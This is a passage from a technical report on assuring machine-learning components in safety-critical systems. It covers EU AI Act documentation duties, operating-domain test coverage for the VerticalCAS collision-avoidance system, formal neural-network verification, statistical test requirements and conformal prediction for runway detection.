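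According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They have to state:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, and the same for robustness and cybersecurity;
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels;
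- any known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a shop might use the smile detector to measure customer satisfaction, although its card rules out emotion detection. The instructions must also describe human oversight measures, maintenance and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. They need to specify the input data and report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

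Article 13 goes further than a model card. By stating an accuracy that the deployer "can expect", the provider makes a claim about future use as well as past tests. But Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require the provider to say what the system does when conditions change. It also requires the provider to list circumstances only if they are known or foreseeable. A provider that never tested a runway detector with camera noise could leave noise off the list, and a regulator would then have to argue that the problem was foreseeable.

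The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) is meant to supply more of the evidence. It maps the fields of a card for industrial time-series models to Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act and adds a protocol for measuring the values entered in those fields.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed these duties without changing the wording of Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought the EU time.

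### What an untested document is worth

Mitchell and colleagues admitted from the beginning that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' integrity. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits as well. Mamirov and colleagues add that users cannot easily check the documents and that regulators lack tools to check them at scale.

Restrictions on use are also difficult to enforce. Chae and colleagues found that only 21% of the 500 models' cards referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61% of the models had permissive licences, most of which leave little or no room for such restrictions. American courts have been sceptical of terms that users never had proper notice of. The developer of a downloadable model usually cannot see what people do with it.

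Even so, an untested claim can have legal consequences. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, refers to what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a system for every kind of photograph therefore cannot easily rely on a narrow limit in the manual later. A provider that states a narrow purpose must still warn about foreseeable misuse.

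Buyers can use these documents in contracts. Arnold and colleagues concede that a FactSheet cannot prevent misuse, but suggest that it could form the basis of a service level agreement, in which a supplier commits to measurable performance. Such an agreement could include a 15% error limit above 80 lux, but a buyer could not enforce a warning about poor generalisation. Such an agreement is little help to someone who downloads a free model and has no contract with its developer.

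Audits depend on written claims too. The German electrical engineering association VDE argues that the documents Article 13 requires support market surveillance, the checks authorities make on products already on sale. In the sentiment study, Kadasi and colleagues could compare their results with a developer's only where the model card gave a score, and they could not repeat the original test because the cards seldom named the data.

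The case for documentation is therefore much stronger when a claim is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. Arnold and colleagues expected customer demand to push suppliers towards better documents, and thought outside certification would probably be compulsory only for the highest-stakes uses. The evidence for that pressure is mixed. Kadasi and colleagues found that more popular sentiment models had fuller cards, though they note that popularity may lead to better documentation rather than result from it. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords on the card among the 500 general-purpose models.

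## Covering the declared conditions with tests and proofs

Developers who declare operating conditions promise performance everywhere within them, but they can test only a finite number of inputs. For the voltage converter, engineers could use physics to infer performance between the tested points. Developers of a learned component have two partial substitutes. They can spread tests across the declared conditions and count how many combinations of conditions they have covered, or they can prove that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a region.

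### Counting the combinations

To count combinations, engineers divide the range of each parameter into intervals called bins. One bin from each parameter makes a cell. In the landing cone, for example, one cell might contain distances from 1.0 to 1.3 nautical miles, roll angles from 0° to 2°, and a similar slice of each of the other four ranges. The engineers remove the cells that cannot occur and check which of the others contain a test. The coverage is then

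coverage = (remaining cells with at least one test) / (all remaining cells).

Dividing each of the landing cone's six parameters into ten bins makes a million cells. Testing each parameter separately would take only 60 tests, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when a steep roll coincides with a long distance.

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD but doesn't say how a developer should demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and tries it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. It comes from *Guaranteeing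 Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) and is modelled on an early version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, which looks up its advice in a very large table. Julian and Kochenderfer replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table with nine small neural networks that take up 103 kilobytes and give the same advice 94.9% of the time.

Stefani and colleagues use five parameters:

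| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then fix the intruder's climb rate, because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. They also ignore the previous advice because, they argue, it keeps the advice consistent from one second to the next and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This leaves 192,000 cells.

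Physical constraints remove more. A near collision requires the altitude difference to shrink to 100 feet by the time of closest approach. With a level intruder, only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap, at 3,200 feet per minute or about 53.3 feet per second at most. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that can still end in a near collision is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet.

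Ten seconds before closest approach, this is about 633 feet, so a cell in which the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart drops out. With more than about 26 seconds left, the aircraft could close the full 1,500 feet, so no cell drops out.

Stefani and colleagues also exclude encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. The two constraints together leave 76,416 cells.

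The test data were 1.97 million rows from the group's earlier simulations. They reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, but the constraints exclude more than two thirds of those. Of the 76,416 cells that the constraints allow, the data reached 2,001, a coverage of 2.62%. The low figure is no surprise, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but it shows that a large dataset can still have low coverage. The procedure also lists the missing cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

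### What the excluded cells could hide

Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but for the altitude limit this is true only if the intruder flies level. Their table of conditions allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If it descends at that rate while the pilot's aircraft climbs, the gap closes twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 to about 1,167 feet. They mention this correction, so the formula is easy to fix. But full coverage of the 76,416 cells would still not test any encounter in which the intruder climbs or descends.

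The altitude limit also accounts only for the moment of closest approach. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that two aircraft could continue in the same direction at the same speed after losing horizontal separation. The aircraft would then have to stay apart vertically for as long as that lasted.

Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to defend, because the network's advice can bring them back together. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending at 400 feet per minute, ten seconds before closest approach. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot responds with the gentlest acceleration in the VerticalCAS design, the aircraft will be only about 10 feet below the intruder at closest approach. A test in this cell could reveal the bad advice, but the exclusion removes the cell from the list.

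The coverage count ignores the previous advice, but Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate network for each of the nine options for that advice. A cell can therefore count as covered after a test of one network, even if the other eight have never run there. This means that coverage does not ensure that the system can correct a mistaken "climb". The aircraft will soon be climbing towards the intruder in a cell that is still on the list, but the network for a previous advice of "climb" may never have been tested in that cell.

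Most of the reduction depends on this weaker constraint. At any altitude difference, half of the climb-rate bins point away from the intruder, so excluding them removes 96,000 of the 192,000 cells. The altitude limit removes fewer than 20,000 of the remaining cells.

Even complete coverage would not show that the network works. Stefani and colleagues stress that a cell counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, whatever the network did there. They refer to an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and that error reaches the output. Covering a cell satisfies only the first condition. The number of tests a cell needs is a statistical question that depends on the performance promised.

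The count also gives every cell equal weight, so engineers may spend as much effort on a very rare encounter as on a common one. Stefani and colleagues would let developers leave out improbable combinations if the certification authority agrees.

### Starting with a smaller domain

Developers can also keep the number of tests manageable by declaring a much narrower range of conditions at first. Kaakai and colleagues mention an approach from the car industry that divides an ODD into micro-ODDs, small parts that each have their own limits and validation tests. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) applies this approach to an automated shunting locomotive in a simulation of a rail yard in Munich. The micro-ODD covers a single movement, from one particular track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

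No list of specific obstacles, such as rabbits, can be complete, so Schäfer and Cichon use plain cubes. The smallest has edges of 0.5 metres, which they take as the size of the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, and the largest has edges of 3 metres, roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon. They ran eight variations of the movement, each once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes, for 56 test runs.

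The locomotive stopped reliably only for cubes smaller than 2 metres. Detection became intermittent at about 2 metres, and with the default settings the software did not recognise larger cubes as objects. Testing only small obstacles, on the assumption that they are the hardest to detect, would have missed this failure. The locomotive also braked for cubes on a neighbouring track, because its digital map represented 1.5 kilometres of curving track with only 27 points. When the track was empty, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

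A few dozen runs exposed serious faults, which is a good reason to start with a small set of tests. The cubes suit this locomotive because it detects obstacles by grouping laser reflections, without identifying them. They would be a poor substitute for real obstacles in tests of a learned camera system, which may respond quite differently to a grey cube than to a person of the same size.

### Proving a property for a whole region

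Formal verification removes the gaps between tests. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement of the form

for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y.

For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain all states in which an intruder approaches from the left within certain ranges of distance and speed, and Y might contain only the outputs that advise "strong right turn". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) is outside Y. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in X.

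The difficulty comes from the network's neurons. In many networks, each neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs max(0, sum), a function called ReLU. For any fixed set of neurons that output zero, the rest of the network is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, too many to check one by one.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Reluplex first solves the linear constraints, then repairs neurons whose values violate the ReLU rule. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing, so it can often avoid checking most combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the encounter,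 and five possible pieces of advice. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

The leading verifiers now use branch-and-bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. The verifier calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. If these are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the input region or a neuron into smaller cases and tries again. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample in one of them.

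A network with two neurons shows why splitting helps. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the property. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, one neuron is always zero in each half, so the output cannot exceed 1 in either half and the property holds for the whole region. Real verifiers calculate tighter limits and therefore need fewer splits.

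Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven verifiers in their 2025 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. Each counterexample is also useful to the developer, because it is an exact input on which the network breaks the requirement.

### Following an encounter through time

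A network can satisfy all these properties and still guide two aircraft into each other. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks because each concerns a single piece of advice. A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to include how they move and how the pilot responds. Researchers call this closed-loop verification.

For VerticalCAS with a level intruder, Julian and Kochenderfer proceeded as follows:

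1. They divided the possible combinations of altitude difference, own climb rate and remaining time into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close in altitude.
2. For each cell, they used a verifier called Reluval to find every piece of advice that each of the nine networks could give anywhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only about 5.5 hours of processor time.
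3. They started with all cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and calculated every state that the aircraft could reach one second later, for any of the possible advice and any permitted pilot response. Every cell that these states touched became part of the next set. They also added cells at the edges of the altitude range, in case an intruder appeared late from above or below.
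4. They repeated the third step until the set either included a near collision or stopped changing.

The set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation and never included a near collision, so VerticalCAS is safe under the stated assumptions for as long as the encounter lasts. Unlike the coverage count, the proof includes aircraft that are moving apart and takes the previous advice into account.

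The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. If a network could give two pieces of advice in a cell, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that it could give either one anywhere in that cell. A successful proof therefore applies to the real system, but a failed one does not show that the system is dangerous.

Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed their assumptions to see where the proof failed. They had assumed that a pilot told to climb accelerates upwards at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared. The proof still worked when they allowed this and the other accelerations to vary by 5 in either direction, but it failed at 6. At 5, the guaranteed separation when the aircraft met fell from 390 to 101 feet, barely above the limit.

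Pilot delays of up to three seconds caused a different problem. The network would advise a descent, reverse that advice because the aircraft was still climbing on earlier advice, and then reverse it again. Near collisions were reachable until Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal.

For HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, the proof failed if the intruder's measured position could be wrong by 5% of its distance. It also failed if the intruder could fly as fast as the pilot's own aircraft.

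An engineer could copy these assumptions almost directly into an operating-envelope declaration. The conditions would include an intruder in level flight, a range of pilot accelerations and a maximum delay, and the promise would be that no near collision occurs. But the declaration would be only as reliable as the assumptions, and no proof about the network can establish how quickly real pilots respond.

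Closed-loop verification still deals mainly with small networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four tools on the same 12 problems as the year before. One problem is a variant of VerticalCAS, and another is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues consider reasoning about networks as parts of physical systems a key challenge.

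### Network size and type of property

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the property concerns a single output. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on standard hardware by speed and by the size of problem they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition. The table gives the 2025 results for that year's winner, α,β-CROWN.

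| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice across a range of states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate stays in range, or changes in the right direction | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 125 | 0 | 75 |
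| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, probably because many of them let only a few pixels change. It left more than a third of the problems unsettled for vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problem sets also exclude easy cases, so a verifier would do better on a random sample of images.

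For the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN proved none of the properties and found counterexamples to nearly all of them. The verifier worked well, and its counterexamples showed that the networks were not robust. Although the networks recognised up to 96% of ordinary German signs, small changes to the pixels could make them misread almost any sign tested.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In one set of 50 competition problems, every problem had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be a mistake. Two tools reported proofs, one for 12 problems and the other for 18. Another tool, NNV, appeared to prove 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, far more than the winner, but it used a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking counterexamples, 19 of those 190 results were incorrect.

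Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because processors round numbers differently. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to check that it allows for rounding on the hardware in the aircraft. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that other software can check.

### Why camera images are harder

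VerticalCAS takes altitudes, climb rates and times as inputs, and its declaration would be written in the same quantities. A verifier can therefore use a declared range directly as an input region, with failure defined by 100 feet of separation.

The runway detector receives pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values make up the images a camera could take from inside the landing cone in clear daylight. A region that allowed every pixel its full range would contain all of those images, but also pictures of forests and random noise. The required output can't be written down either, because "contains a runway" has no formula.

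Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They start from one image x₀ whose correct label a person has supplied, and prove that

for every image x in which each pixel value differs from x₀ by at most ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

In the vision-transformer problems, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale and too small a change for a person to see. The proof extends a single test result to an enormous number of nearly identical images. It does not cover the next approach to the runway, where almost every pixel is different. Robustness is also different from accuracy, and the two transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

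These regions are tiny compared with an operating envelope. One problem set in the 2025 competition tests whether a network still recognises objects in a room when the camera moves. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the landing cone is three nautical miles long. Another set uses a simplified object detector, the competition's closest match to the runway detector, with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of this set's 72 properties, but each required only that at least one box still identify the object, a much looser criterion than the one in the runway experiment.

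Local robustness is better suited to the camera noise that made the runway detector fail, because the formula directly describes a limit on pixel noise. A developer could set ε to match the worst noise the camera is likely to produce, then try to prove robustness around each test image. The usefulness of the results would still depend on whether those images represent the approaches the aircraft will fly.

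Some researchers reduce the image problem to a few dimensions by placing an image generator in front of the network. In one competition problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, so the verifier has only four inputs to cover. The problem has 60 properties, each requiring the network's output to stay close to a simpler model's. Several tools settled all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

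Like a declaration, such a proof covers a range of aircraft positions, but only for images that the generator can produce. The developer would still have to show that these images match what a real camera captures. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on images from other sources, so a result proved for generated images may not hold for real ones.

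## How much evidence a performance promise needs

Developers still can't prove an error rate for most networks that interpret camera images, so they have to support a promised rate with tests. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how low that rate is.

### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a developer promises that a component fails on less than a share p of its inputs. If the true failure rate were exactly p, the component would pass one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer chooses n so that this probability is only 5%, because a component that breaks the promise would then seldom get through. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

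n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is about 3/p. Statisticians say that n tests without a failure support the promise with 95% confidence.

| Promised failure rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A developer can allow some failures, but has to decide how many before the tests start. For a promised failure rate of 1%, allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The component also has to be much better than the promise to be likely to pass. A component with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail the 299-test trial 78% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail it about a quarter of the time.

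The number of tests grows quickly when the promise applies to each combination of conditions separately. Supporting a 1% limit in each of the 76,416 cells of the collision-avoidance study takes 299 tests per cell, or about 22.8 million in total. Even then, if the true rate were 1% in every cell, about 3,800 cells would pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all the cells at once, the developer needs 1,417 tests per cell, or about 108 million in total. That many tests are feasible for a small network in a fast simulation, but not for photographs from real flights.

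The formula also requires independent tests. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during a landing produces hundreds of nearly identical images, and if the detector works on one, it will probably work on the next. A thousand images from one approach therefore provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

### Very low failure rates

The most often quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

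Testing cannot establish such a rate in any reasonable time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran one copy continuously, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

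Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t₀ hours of faultless operation the probability of another t faultless hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in a million of running a billion. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion was even.

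Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

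Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but their calculation requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in this combined category than for human drivers over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

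This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people where they operate. But most of it comes from a commercial service, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what test drives could show before release. Waymo bases its release decisions on a separate safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence. The miles also span many versions of the software, and a strict calculation would count each version's miles separately.

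Simulation can supply far more tests than road or flight trials. Littlewood and Strigini accept in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers have made test length less of a problem. The doubt is then whether the simulator, and the program that judges whether each output is correct, can be trusted. This doubt is serious for the runway detector, as the X-Plane results showed.

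### What earlier evidence and redundancy can add

A good track record is only limited evidence that the next product will meet its target. Suppose a company has used a development method n times and every product met its target. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

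How much redundancy helps depends on whether failures are independent. Three teams could write three versions of a program, and the system could take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input per second, the system's failure probability over an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anything up to 10⁻².

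Experiments give good reason to doubt that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly. This probably applies to learned components too, since three runway detectors trained on the same images are likely to struggle with the same hazy approach. Testing can't rule out very rare simultaneous failures either, because a century of testing would most likely miss a failure that two versions share once in ten million hours.

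A different argument uses the probability that a program contains no faults. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* derives cautious conclusions from an assessor's estimate of this probability and some beliefs about the failure rate if the program is imperfect. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that this can work for machine learning, because failures of learned models are so easy to find. They are surely right about networks that process camera images. The proof for VerticalCAS comes closer to showing perfection, but only for very small networks and under stated assumptions about pilots and intruder aircraft.

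The argument is more useful for a simple backup that takes over when the learned component fails. Suppose the learned component fails on at most one demand in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 failure-free tests to support, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the backup is flawless. Whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which input happens to be difficult, so the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most

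1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

This holds only if the reasons for doubting the two components are unrelated and the backup can always act when needed. The 99.9% also needs its own justification. Still, the developer has replaced a claim that evidence could not support with two that it might. Strigini (2025) similarly argues in workshop slides that writing out a probabilistic argument can rescue an outlandish claim, but usually by making it more modest and showing what further evidence it needs.

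### Why the mix of conditions matters

Even a well-supported error rate is an average, so it holds only if each condition occurs as often in use as in the tests.

Take a pedestrian detector whose declaration permits driving by day and by night. Night scenes make up 2% of the test images, and the detector errs on 20% of them. Its total error rate is 1%, so its rate by day must be

(1% − 2% × 20%) / 98% ≈ 0.61%.

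A delivery company now buys the detector and takes 30% of its images at night. The error rate becomes

30% × 20% + 70% × 0.61% ≈ 6.4%.

The detector has not changed and every input is still inside the operating envelope, yet the company sees more than six times as many errors as it expected from the tests.

Bensalem and colleagues build the mix into their definition of the error rate. If u(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and f(x) and Ω(x) are again the network's answer and the correct one, then

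error rate = sum of u(x) over all x for which f(x) ≠ Ω(x).

Software engineers call u the operational profile. Without it, the error rate has no definite value.

A declaration therefore has to state either a usage mix or a separate promise for each condition. The mix can be a simple limit, such as night images making up no more than 5% of use. Within that limit, the pedestrian detector's error rate stays below about 1.6%, and the delivery company can check its own share by counting its night images. Separate promises, such as error rates of 1% by day and 25% by night, are safer because they hold for any proportion of day and night images. With them, the company would also have known about the high night error rate before it bought the detector.

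Separate promises need separate tests, though. A random set of 299 test images with 2% night scenes contains about six of them, and even if the system gets all six right, the developer can only claim a night error rate below 39%. The mix of scenes can also vary within each condition. "Night" covers both lit streets and unlit country roads, and a company that drives mostly on unlit roads may see an error rate above 25%. At some point the developer has to stop dividing conditions and assume that the mix within each one is stable enough.

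When Waymo compared its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, it had to account for some parts of a city having higher crash rates than others. It recalculated the human rate as if people drove in each area as often as its cars do. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The cities in the comparison also have little snow, so the results are not evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

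### Conformal prediction

A developer can sometimes make a more useful promise by letting the model give a less precise answer. Conformal prediction widens a trained model's answers until they contain the truth with a chosen probability. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to runway detection in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. The later stages search for the runway's corners only inside the detector's box, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil the position estimate.

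For one side of the box, say the left, the method works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. On each image, measure how many pixels the true runway extends beyond the left side of the predicted box. The score is negative if the box already reaches too far.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error the developer will tolerate.
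4. On every new image, move the left side of the box outwards by that many pixels.

With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, the rank is 90. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the calibration images, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks when all 100 scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing at rank 90 or below, in which case the widened box reaches far enough. This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, though a poor network gets larger boxes.

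A box has four sides, so Zouzou and colleagues give each side a quarter of the permitted error. The result is

P(the true box lies inside the widened box) ≥ 1 − α.

They tested this with α = 30%, a promise of only 70%. Across two detectors and two ways of widening the boxes, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the widened boxes contained the whole runway. The widening moved each side by an average of 7 to 12 pixels.

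The improvement was still large. The original detectors reached 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard score based on overlap with the true box. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3, because the detectors found the runway but nearly always cut off its edges. Widening the boxes raised these scores to between 53 and 57 and lowered the standard score by at most about four points.

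Conformal prediction also needs more data as the promised failure rate falls. In step 3, the rank must not exceed n, or there is no score to use. With four sides, this requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, which is 3,999 for a promise of 99.9% and about 4 billion for a failure rate of one in a billion. The method also can't help when the detector misses the runway, because there is no box to widen.

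The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but foggy images violate it if the calibration set contains only clear ones. Zouzou and colleagues list the dependence on exchangeability among the method's limitations. The guarantee is also an average over the usage mix, so the widened boxes could contain nearly every runway at close range, miss most distant ones, and still meet the 70% promise. Developers who want a promise for each distance can calibrate separately for each, which requires more images.

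If developers know how the mix will change, they can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues published a weighted version of the method in 2019. Each calibration image receives the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration),

and step 3 then finds the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies, with the new image's own weight counted as if its score were infinitely large. In the pedestrian example, night images go from 2% to 30%, so each gets a weight of 15, while each day image gets about 0.71. Among 1,000 calibration images, the 20 taken at night would then carry 30% of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, the whole set is worth only about 200 equally weighted images.

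The weighted version needs accurate weights, and it cannot handle a condition missing from the calibration set, because there are no images of that condition to weight. It also assumes that only the frequency of inputs has changed and that each input still has the same correct answer.

### Guarantees that allow refusal

Some theorists have dropped the requirement that the developer know how conditions will change. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use. The unlabelled inputs can come from any distribution, and the algorithm is allowed to refuse to answer.

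*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that can refuse individual inputs. The algorithm first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It then looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. The training data cannot show which of the two is right, so the algorithm refuses the inputs on which they disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

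This certifies that the classifier makes few errors on the new inputs, not counting those it refuses, and that it would refuse few inputs from the training distribution. The classifier may still refuse most of the new inputs, or all of them if conditions have changed completely.

Finding the rivals takes the most computation. According to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), such methods rely on solving learning problems that researchers believe take more than polynomial time, even for very simple rules such as "A and B and not C".

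Klivans and colleagues ask for a decision about the new data as a whole. Their algorithm either rejects the data or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε;
- if the new distribution is the same as the training distribution, it accepts.

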